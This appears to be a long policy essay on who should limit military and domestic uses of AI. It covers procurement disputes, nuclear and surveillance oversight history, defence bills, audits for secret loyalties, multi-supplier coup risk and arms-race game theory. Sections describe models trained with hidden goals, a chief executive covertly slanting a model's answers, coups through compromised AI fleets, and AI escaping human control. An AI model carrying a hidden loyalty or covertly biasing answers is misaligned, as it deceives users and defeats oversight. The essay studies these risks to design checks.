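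The interviewer pointed out that Boeing doesn't tell the air force what to do with its aircraft. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, whereas the computing that goes into AI models doubles every four months. She objected that Congress might then never catch up, and a temporary exception could last for ever. He answered that the issues are few, so there is "only catching up once". This is the weakest part of his case, because a model that gains new abilities every few months will probably keep creating uses that lawmakers have not considered.

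His second step supports only one of his two exceptions. Anthropic's engineers know better than the Pentagon how often Claude misreads an image, which is a good reason to listen to them about autonomous weapons, but they have no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should have. The argument for the surveillance exception is that Anthropic is independent, since it is not the one that wants to watch people. Thompson, who has worried about digital surveillance for years, finds Anthropic more persuasive on surveillance than on weapons. On weapons, he thinks the question is whether the country trusts its military to judge.

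Amodei's position is temporary only if Anthropic would accept whatever Congress decided, including a decision to allow the use. Anthropic could still refuse to sell on Ball's grounds, as a seller free to do so, but it could no longer claim to be setting limits only because Congress has been slow to act.

### Neither the state nor a company alone

Patel says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that nobody is qualified to be the steward of superintelligence. He thinks a company that controlled the character of the whole future workforce would have far too much power, and he does not think a government would be better. He concludes that neither should have sole control, and hopes that having many competing developers will prevent that. He would have laws ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and restrict what the government may do with AI.

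He opposes a general AI regulator, and thinks Anthropic has been naive to ask for one. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a would-be despot could use them against any model he disliked. A model that criticised the government's tariffs might be called "manipulative", and one that refused to help with surveillance might be called a threat to national security. He points to the older laws that the Pentagon had already used to threaten Anthropic.

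Patel admits that competition can fail as a safeguard, because a government needs only one willing vendor. So he too relies on legislation. That means asking a state he distrusts to outlaw its own abuses, but he can reasonably say that banning particular conduct gives officials less discretion than letting them license models.

Patel's view depends on his forecast of how many companies will be at the frontier. He says he would no longer accept private control if one developer gained an insurmountable lead and might use it to take over the world. He and Thompson therefore disagree more about that forecast than about principle.

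### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Thompson argues that the United States would have every incentive to destroy a private company that built nuclear weapons and dictated terms to the military. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in 2024 called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. Congress faced a version of this decision in 1946, when it decided in the Atomic Energy Act who would control the technology behind the atomic bomb.

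The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took the bomb programme away from the army and gave it to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members, and the Senate confirmed them. The commission owned all fissionable material, such as enriched uranium, and almost every plant that could produce it. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons. Information about weapons and fissionable material was secret unless the commission released it. The president decided how many bombs to build and when to hand them to the armed forces. The commission had to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed".

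This solved the problem Thompson describes, since no company could withhold a bomb or attach conditions to it. It also meant that generals had to go through civilians to get the weapons. The commission hired outside institutions for their expertise. The University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, and General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford.

The commission did much worse on independence. It made the bombs, tested them and told the public whether the tests were safe. From 1951 it exploded them in Nevada and assured people living downwind that they were in no danger. It was 1990 before Congress set up compensation for those who developed cancer. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the commission, largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

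President Truman at first refused to give the US armed forces custody of nuclear weapons, but by the early 1960s they held most of the stockpile.

The state owned all nuclear technology only until a civilian market appeared. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence, and ten years later it let them own the fuel. AI had a civilian market from the start, which is the main reason the comparison with nuclear technology fits badly. Patel likens AI to industrialisation, which produced chemical weapons and bombers. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons, rather than by giving the government a right to any factory it wanted.

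Thompson himself points out a financial difference. Robert Noyce, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, would sell chips to the government but not design them for it, because its orders were too small to cover development costs. Thompson puts the government's AI contracts in the single-digit billions of dollars and the industry's capital spending in the hundreds of billions a year. A state-owned developer would need either an enormous budget or civilian customers. Foreign customers might also stay away. Ball says many already avoid Chinese technology companies because they regard those companies as assets of the Chinese military.

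Controlling the material would also be harder. Enriched uranium comes from large plants and sets off detectors, but someone can copy a model's weights onto a drive. If applied to AI, the act's secrecy rules would cover research that thousands of people already do in universities and ordinary companies.

The comparison works better for a narrow part of the technology. A state could own the models built to design weapons or attack networks, and guard their weights as closely as it guards warheads, while private companies kept selling general models. This would resemble the arrangement after 1954 more than the one before it. The data centres used for the largest training runs are also hard to hide.

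### A single state-run project

Some people would still prefer the government to merge the leading developers into one public project. The merger would end the commercial race between them and might protect the models better against theft. It would also prevent any chief executive from using the models to gain personal power. If Congress created the project, it would have far more democratic legitimacy than any company.

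The main defect of a state project is that the same government would build the system, use it and judge its use. A private developer can at least refuse, give up the contract or complain in public, whereas the head of a state project would answer to the president. Secrecy would make it hard for voters to learn of misuse and punish it. The project's researchers would understand the model well, but no rival would have a comparable model to check it against. A small group inside the government would also have the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

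TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026) summarises an interview in which Ball rejects state ownership because it could lead to tyranny. He would have regulators supervise each developer as a whole, much as they supervise banks, and have the government use the Defense Production Act only to get priority access to computing in an emergency.

Patel's exception for a runaway leader is the best argument for a state project. If one company were about to gain such a lead, public ownership might be less bad. But someone outside the project would still need the authority to refuse particular uses, and the history of the bomb suggests that a president can weaken that separation within about 15 years.

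| Decider | Democratic authorisation | Accountability | Knowledge of the system | Independence from the user | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected executive | Strong | At elections, if voters find out | Good on operations, weaker on the model | None | Until the next order or president |
| Legislature | Strongest | At elections, for public votes | Weak without expert help | Moderate, less when the president's party controls it | Until repeal |
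| Courts | Indirect, through the laws they apply | Low by design, apart from appeals | Limited to what the parties show them | Strong | Strong |
| Private developer | None | To owners, customers and the law | Best on the model, often poor on its use | Moderate, since the user pays | Until the contract or management changes |
| State-run project | Strong if a statute creates it | Weak under secrecy | Strong | None | The project may outlast its limits |

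At least while developers choose the rules a model follows, any order it refuses by itself is a limit set by its developer, or by the state project that built it. The model is therefore not a separate candidate for setting limits.

### When a president defies a court

Suppose a court orders an agency to stop using AI to build files on protesters, and the president tells the agency to continue. Luckey's principle favors the court, because he wants companies to follow the law and judges decide what the law is. A supplier that stopped work would therefore not be imposing its own limit. But if "elected command" means obeying the president until he accepts the ruling, the principle no longer protects the democracy that is supposed to justify it.

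Thompson would ask whom the people with guns obey. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him, and he gave them back the same day. Defying the ruling might have been hard, because the managers, workers and officials he relied on had all read it. A president with an obedient AI workforce would need fewer such people. Amodei, Ball and Patel would all let a developer refuse in such a case, and it is hard to see a good objection when the refusal enforces a public judgment. A state-run project is weaker in this respect because it leaves nobody outside the government to refuse.

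The case is harder if the programme is secret. Astral Codex Ten doubts that a company could challenge an illegal classified request in court, since it might not even be able to mention the request. If so, there may never be a court ruling to follow.

### When a developer withdraws mid-operation

Luckey's argument is strongest here. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Cutting off an existing service in the middle of a battle would be worse. Patel, who supports Anthropic, says that no military can give a contractor a kill switch over technology it relies on. He imagines Musk reserving the right to cut off the army if it fights a war that Congress has not authorised.

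Amodei's distinction between areas of use and operations would help. A developer can say before the sale what it will not supply, and it can decline to renew, but it should give the customer enough notice to change suppliers. Anthropic promised to keep supplying its models during a transition, at nominal cost. The danger is greater when a company runs the model on its own servers, because it could switch the model off, whereas Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has delivered.

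A notice period should not apply when the operation itself is a crime. No company should have to keep supplying a model for six months while a government uses it to aim weapons at a crowd. A court order would be the best trigger for an immediate stop, because the company would not be making the decision, but a court may not act in time. Any rule strict enough to reassure a commander that supply will continue will sometimes require a developer to help with something terrible.

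### When a chief executive uses his own model

Suppose a senator wants to break up a large developer, and the company's chief executive secretly has its public model give voters less flattering answers about the senator. Limits on procurement do not apply, because the company has sold nothing to the government. Ball's property argument is little help, because the company owns the model. The First Amendment also protects much corporate political speech. Federal law would probably stop the company from giving a campaign free use of its best model, because corporations cannot contribute to federal candidates. It is much less clear that any law forbids secretly slanting the model's answers.

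The competitors Patel points to would help if users noticed a bias and switched, but a small bias is difficult to notice. The rule in Anthropic's constitution against helping Anthropic seize power is welcome, though Anthropic can change it. Thompson expects the government to strike at a company that acts like a rival power, but a president who disliked the same senator might leave the company alone.

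This case is the best reason not to let developers set their own limits, however well they have behaved as suppliers. It doesn't support a state-run project either, because the president could do the same thing and voters would have no competing model to switch to. Only a legislature could require every developer to disclose such instructions, and it would have to act before the senator lost her seat.

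### When the legislature does nothing

This is roughly the present situation, although members of Congress have made new proposals, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines. A day before Hegseth's deadline, Castro's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) called for Congress to intervene. As long as Congress does not intervene, Schneier and Sanders' position provides no limits beyond existing law.

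The executive gains most from the delay. On a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might rely in good faith on the department's guidelines about autonomous weapons, and that the department was happy to agree because it could change them. Under Luckey's rule, a supplier could do nothing about this. Under Amodei's, the developer's exceptions would last for years and begin to look like private legislation. Neither is attractive, but a supplier's exceptions leave some restraint in place where there would otherwise be none. They do less damage if they are few, public and settled before the sale, and if the government remains free to buy elsewhere.

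Congress can make its own inaction less harmful by giving powers an expiry date. Section 702 had one, and it lapsed when its supporters could not find the votes to renew it. A law could similarly let the executive use AI for a sensitive purpose for only three years at a time. The president would have to persuade Congress to renew the power, and critics would no longer need a majority to end it.

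## Institutional checks on governments and developers

A law that bars an agency from building files on protesters achieves little unless someone outside the agency can discover the files and make it stop. Since the 1970s the United States has relied on congressional committees, courts and inspectors to check its intelligence services in this way. Their record is the best available evidence of how similar checks on AI would work.

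### From the Church Committee to Snowden

In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on opponents of the Vietnam War. The Senate set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church, whose committee could demand secret documents and question officials under oath. It found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters, and that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. It also found that telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of most telegrams leaving the country for thirty years.

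The inquiry led to permanent intelligence committees in both chambers and to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required the government to get an order from a new secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. But the committee mostly exposed programmes that had already ended. The FBI had closed its campaign against King and other activists in 1971, after burglars stole files from one of its offices and sent them to newspapers.

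After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had the NSA tap some Americans' international calls without warrants from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. His administration told only a few members of Congress. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. The programme continued, and the New York Times revealed it to the public in 2005.

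The secret court approved the bulk collection of phone records, but it heard only the government's side. By the end of 2012 it had rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. That figure makes the judges look more compliant than they were, because they also made the government change many applications, including about a quarter of those from three months of 2013. Their dependence on the NSA for facts was a worse problem. In 2009 they learned that the agency had been checking new phone records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the standard the court had set.

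Ordinary courts could do even less. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages, since the government kept its interceptions secret. A month later Senator Wyden publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew the answer was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so.

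In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a secret court order for the bulk collection of phone records. Civil-liberties groups could now show that the NSA had collected their records, and in 2015 they won an appeals court ruling against the programme. Congress voted to end the bulk collection less than a month later. Snowden also exposed foreign surveillance that many people would consider legitimate, and the government charged him with espionage.

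Official overseers had known for years about the NSA's collection of phone records before Edward Snowden leaked it, but those who objected could not tell the public. AI could make such leaks rarer, since an agency that gives the kind of work Snowden did to AI agents employs fewer people who might object.

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside agencies, can read their secret files, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can recommend that an agency stop a programme but cannot order it to, and the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate them. Also in January 2025, Trump removed three members of the privacy oversight board that had examined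 the phone-records programme, which left the board without a quorum.

### What the defence bills would require

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that Congress already gets regular information about autonomous weapons through the annual defence authorisation act. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09 or waives its requirements. It must also report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The committees can question officials about these reports, but they need a new law to stop a weapon. The Pentagon also doesn't have to tell them if it extends a waiver beyond the period it first announced.

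The act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. A powerful model reserved for ten senior officials would not have to be assessed, although Forethought worries about this kind of exclusive access.

The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 is much more demanding. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, interrupt it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and it assigns testing to an office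 whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Most of this addresses unreliable weapons. Senator Coons co-wrote the proposal behind the committee's draft, and bill text from his office (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) sorts systems by the danger to people "should the system fail to act as designed". Under that test, a drone that worked as designed would raise no concern, even if its user were planning a coup.

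The draft's surveillance clause could matter more. It would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association considers the clause less specific than rival Democratic proposals. Because the clause is part of a defence bill, it would probably leave the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security free to use AI in these ways.

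The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its policy and would need to set procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. The bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Neither draft appears to settle whether a supplier may forbid a lawful use of its AI. Both promote competition among AI suppliers, and the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) has a section on supply-chain-risk information.

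Congress can also attach conditions to money. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate draft restricts some officials' travel money until they meet set objectives. These officials include Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Bigger conditions have sometimes worked. Congress ended the bombing of Cambodia in August 1973 by cutting off the funds. But after it forbade spending on the Nicaraguan Contras in 1984, White House officials raised money for them by secretly selling missiles to Iran. Cheap AI would make such conditions easier to evade. On Dwarkesh Patel's forecast, processing the country's camera feeds would cost $32 million a year after three years, and a programme that small could be hidden in a trillion-dollar defence budget.

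Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed a final version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then write their own. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, plans more public testimony from officials and a new subcommittee for investigations. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats also intend to examine federal agencies' AI surveillance tools. A committee run by the president's opponents has much more reason to look for misuse than one run by allies. But with about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats are well short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto.

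### Auditing a model for a secret loyalty

An AI system with a secret loyalty would behave well in ordinary tests, so auditors have to search for the loyalty deliberately. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four other teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

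This is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample, and none of them faced a chief executive using thousands of AI researchers to defeat the audit. Forethought also wants outside auditors to see the training code and its change history, because planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces there. If a company refuses, Forethought would accept an internal team with full access and outside auditors with less, but that is a poor substitute when the main suspect appoints the internal team.

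Auditors also need to know that the military installs the model they examined. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's parameters, can show this because it changes if anyone alters them. It can't show that the model was clean to begin with, and every legitimate update needs a new audit. Auditors can stop a delivery only if a law or contract requires their approval.

An audit for hidden loyalties also reveals nothing new about a model that openly obeys the president, but a published model specification could help. Forethought recommends sharing the full document with legislators from all major parties when the stakes are high, and publishing a redacted version. A senator who read that a robot must obey the president over a court could object before the army bought it. But specifications describe what the developer intended, so the developer should also publish how well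 the model follows them.

### Logs and joint authorisation

A plotter can divide his work into requests that each look harmless. A request to search a network for weaknesses, for instance, could also come from a defender who wants to repair them. Forethought therefore recommends that reviewers examine usage logs over many sessions, together with each user's role. The reviewers need copies that the user's superiors cannot delete. The military can reasonably object that a second set of operational logs gives spies another target, so the copies might have to stay with a cleared inspector or the secret surveillance court.

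Forethought also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would partly replace employees who tip off the press. Commanders would worry about false alarms, but a false alarm that only starts an inquiry would do less damage than an AI system's refusal in battle.

Joint authorisation lets people stop an order before anyone carries it out. Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need their approval, possibly with a judicial veto. American nuclear forces already require two officers to act together to launch a missile. This guards against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order a launch. A joint rule for AI would have the same weakness if the president could dismiss everybody whose approval he needed.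 Orders to armed systems operating inside the country could require a judge's approval. That would be too slow for missile defence, but a decision to send robots into an American city rarely has to be made within seconds.

### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought advises governments to develop military AI with systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems cannot spread through the whole force. If, for illustration, each supplier's system independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, relying on one supplier would carry a 5% risk of a coup through a compromised system.

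With three suppliers of equal size, the risk depends on how many of them a coup needs. If it needs two, the risk is the chance that exactly two are compromised (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) plus the chance that all three are (0.05³). That is about 0.7%, a seventh of the 5% risk with a single supplier. If one compromised supplier is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, nearly triple the single-supplier risk.

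The number of suppliers a plotter needs for a coup depends largely on how the army arranges its forces. If any one of three suppliers' fleets could seize the capital before the others reacted, three companies have the opportunity that one had before. If any two fleets can stop the third, a plotter needs two suppliers. If a single supplier's robots guard the capital, the risk is again 5%, however many suppliers the army uses elsewhere.

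The army could go further and require all three systems to agree on every important order. The risk of a coup would fall to about one in 8,000, but there would be a 14% chance that a compromised supplier could paralyse the country's defences. Requiring only two of the three to agree is a better balance, since no single supplier could then start an attack or block one.

Real suppliers are not independent, because they may use the same cloud provider, open-source code or integrator, and one spy ring could infiltrate all of them. In the table, each supplier's total risk is still 5%, but part of it comes from a flaw that compromises all three at once.

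| Part of the 5% that comes from a shared flaw | Risk if a coup needs two suppliers | Risk if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 14.3% |
| 1 percentage point | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5 percentage points | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| All 5 percentage points | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Even a one-point shared flaw doubles the risk in the supposedly safe arrangement. A government that buys from three suppliers but connects them all through one contractor's software may have gained much less safety than it thinks.

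The calculation covers only secret loyalty, not a head of state who has all three fleets openly trained to obey him and can replace a supplier that refuses, as the Pentagon replaced Anthropic. The president's June memorandum told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to update their procurement so that they could rapidly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. That makes the state less vulnerable to a vendor's chief executive, whether he is disloyal or refuses on grounds of conscience.

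### Employees, boards and trusts

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them. A company may keep some of them for its own use, and its employees are then the people most likely to notice misuse. US federal law protects defence contractors' employees who report illegal conduct on a contract, but it excludes disclosures about the intelligence agencies. Companies have also deterred whistleblowers. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose their vested shares if they didn't promise never to criticise it.

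Stix and colleagues recommend that developers adopt written rules on which employees may use their strongest internal models, and set up a board to oversee internal deployment. They also recommend that developers tell government agencies what a system can do before using it themselves. But if only the executive branch gets this information, the president learns about a powerful new tool before Congress does, so Forethought recommends telling legislators as well.

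A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, but they may not be able to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The board failed because the company could not run without its employees. If AI systems did the research, the outcome of such a dispute might depend on whether the directors or the chief executive controlled those systems.

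Anthropic created a trust to choose a majority of the company's directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so the directors cannot remove him.

### The measures of 2026

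In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could notice a suspicious training run long before a customer tested the finished model. But they would be there at the company's invitation, and they would not see what an agency does with the model on a classified network.

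Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could be valuable if the companies let it look for secret loyalties. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and its reported terms restrict developers, not the government. Trump said he would choose the person to oversee it.

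In October Trump put Jay Clayton, who also leads the intelligence agencies, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). Clayton may see more of the government's use of AI than any outsider could, but he answers to the president and would be judging his own agencies.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees responsible for addressing the risk of such incidents if they report a catastrophic danger. The law applies only to developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk explicitly excludes lawful federal government activity. Like California, Illinois can regulate companies through its own law, but the Constitution prevents either state from telling the Pentagon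 how to use what it buys.

In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. An obedient AI workforce could plant a secret loyalty in the new models at that stage, so this might be the most useful of the new proposals against a chief executive. The act too would regulate developers. Of the measures proposed or adopted in 2026, the Senate's defence bill comes closest to limiting the government's own use of AI, but it may expire within weeks.

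### A head of state and a chief executive

The same check can work well against one kind of plotter and hardly at all against the other.

| Check | Against a head of state | Against a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes and budget conditions | Strong while officials obey them, but he can veto new ones | Strong if Congress acts before he does |
| Courts | Can order him to stop if someone has evidence and he complies | Strong, since he has no lawful force with which to resist |
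| Inspectors general and intelligence committees | See secret programmes, but he can dismiss the inspectors | See little beyond government contracts |
| Audits for secret loyalty | Little use if the AI obeys him openly | The main defence, given full access |
| Published specifications | Expose a rule that puts him above the law | Do not expose a hidden loyalty |
| Logs and joint authorisation | Work if he cannot dismiss the reviewers and approvers | Work if he cannot switch them off |
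| Several suppliers | May help him replace one that refuses | Strong if a coup needs more than one |
| Whistleblowers | Risk prosecution over secrets | Have patchy protection and may lose their jobs to AI |
| Boards and trusts | None | Can dismiss him if they find out and he lacks the votes to stop them |

A chief executive who misuses AI is easier to stop than a head of state once somebody discovers the misuse, because police and courts can act against him, but discovering it is difficult. A head of state is more likely to act openly and claim that the law is on his side, so discovery does less to stop him. Stopping him usually requires other officials to act against their own superior.

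Veto power makes new limits on a president hard to pass, but not impossible. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill in January 2021. Members of both parties wanted that bill for many reasons besides limiting the president, so defence bills are a good place to put limits on military AI.

A president and the head of an AI company might also plot together. The president could protect the company's head from investigation in return for models that obey the president. Audits ordered by the executive branch would then be worthless, and so would the company's promise to refuse illegal orders. The remaining checks would be Congress, the courts, rival developers, and any government or company employees willing to talk.

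### Whether a leader would remove the checks first

Anyone who wants to seize power has a reason to act first against the people who could stop him. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that some would be outside his control, such as limits that a developer enforces on its own servers, or government oversight of a company. It also argues that many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, it expects even powerful people to accept limits more readily before anyone knows who will end up in control.

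The dismissals of January 2025 are good evidence for the objection. The president removed the inspectors in one night, and the court ruling came eight months later, too late to help them. But newspapers reported the dismissals within hours. Removing a check warns everyone else, and that warning is useful as long as soldiers, judges and engineers can still refuse to cooperate. It would be of very little use after machines had taken over most of their work. Congress therefore needs to put the checks in place before the government automates its police and armed forces, and a leader who wants to remove them will find it easiest to do so afterwards.

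Officials may also weaken the checks without any bad intent. The Pentagon's January AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department that accepts this argument might cut its testing office, extend a waiver and switch off logs that slow the system down. Each decision could have an honest explanation, but together they would leave a later leader unmonitored. Forethought sensibly advises designing safeguards that reduce productivity only slightly, so that officials have fewer excuses to drop them.

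Congress could also discourage the president from removing an independent auditor. It might allow the government to operate armed AI systems inside the United States only while the auditor certified them, with a new certificate due every six months. If the president dismissed the auditor, the authority to use the systems would end when the current certificate expired. Software keys could expire on the same date, so anyone who kept using the systems would have to bypass a technical lock as well as break the law. However, a partisan dispute over the auditor's appointment could disable systems the country needed, so it would be unwise to apply the rule to forces that defend against foreign attack.

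## Rivalry between states and international limits

A country can give judges and auditors power over its own AI systems, but not over a rival's. This is probably the best argument against usage limits. If the United States forbids a military use of AI and China doesn't, American forces may lose to China's, and the limit will have protected nobody. Even Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024).

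### A game between two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain a military use of AI or race ahead with it, and assign invented values to the outcomes. If one state races alone, it gains an advantage worth 4 and its rival gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. If both hold back, each gets 3 because they save money and avoid accidents.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is unstable because each side gains by breaking it.

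Verification helps if it exposes cheating early enough for the other state to respond. Suppose inspectors catch a state that races in secret with probability *q*, and its rival then races too, so that both get 2. Cheating is worth 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) on average, which is less than the 3 from complying once *q* exceeds one half, so fairly poor inspectors would be good enough. A decisive weapon would be much harder to control than a useful one, because it raises the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 12, inspectors would have to catch more than 90% of cheats.

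A shared danger changes the payoffs. Suppose that if either state or both race, this lowers both states' payoffs by 2, perhaps because an AI system might escape human control. Racing alone is now worse than mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. If the rival is racing anyway, however, the danger already exists and joining in is still the better choice. This is a trust dilemma, and with these numbers a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

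Racing might also endanger only the state that does it, for example if an obedient robot army made a coup at home easier. In that case, restraint is the better choice even if a rival races.

| Version of the game | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | When restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger from racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Never, without verification |
| Danger costs both states 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | If the rival is more than 50% likely to restrain |
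| Danger costs each racer 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Always |

### Limits that cost little

A ban on domestic mass surveillance belongs in the last row. It hardly weakens an army, because China's ability to read its own residents' messages does not help it fight the American navy. The United States can therefore adopt such a ban without a Chinese promise to do the same. The ban may make foreign spies harder to find among the population, and it may slow the AI industry, since the Chinese procurement study by Beraja and colleagues suggests that surveillance contracts can help a country's AI firms grow. But a government can subsidise those firms by buying other software.

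A drone that needs an operator is useless once the enemy jams its link, so a state that unilaterally gives up fully autonomous weapons may be at a military disadvantage against one that doesn't. Anthropic's exclusions of autonomous weapons and surveillance should therefore be judged separately. The objection that a state will fall behind its rivals is serious for autonomous weapons, at least once they are reliable, but weak for surveillance.

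Past arms control fits this pattern. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Soviets signed a 1972 ban that had no provision for inspections, and then built a huge secret programme. The United States kept to the ban anyway, since it had nuclear weapons and little use for biological ones. By contrast, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026, because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined it.

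### The case against racing to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman answer the most extreme form of the race objection, which concerns superintelligence, or AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to build it first assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They also assume that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, and reply that a state would then have to overcome three dangers to win.

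The first is war. A rival that shares these assumptions would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because the data centres would be so large that they would be hard to hide. Good security might make an attack more likely, since a rival that can steal the research can keep up without attacking.

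The state might also lose control of the AI it built. An advantage is decisive only if AI improves too fast for anyone to catch up, and that speed would leave very little time to work out how to control the system.

The last danger is that an American victory in the race could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies, whether a company, a project leader or a group of officials, could also defeat domestic opponents. The public would have little say, because a race would encourage speed and secrecy.

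In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Their table prints the last two numbers in the opposite order, but only this order fits their text.) A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above one in nine, which even weak verification might establish. In the invented game above, the threshold was 50%. To lower it to one in nine, the shared danger would have to reduce payoffs by 9, three times the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the game without danger. Their optimism thus depends on the danger being very large and on leaders believing that it is.

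Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Verification that brought the estimated chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision. A more honest estimate of the risk of losing control might also reverse it, since governments tend to trust their own engineers and may underestimate that risk.

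The argument is also weak because it treats each state as a single actor. The third danger, concentrated power, threatens citizens, but whoever ends up holding that power might welcome it. A president may therefore want a race that Congress has good reason to oppose.

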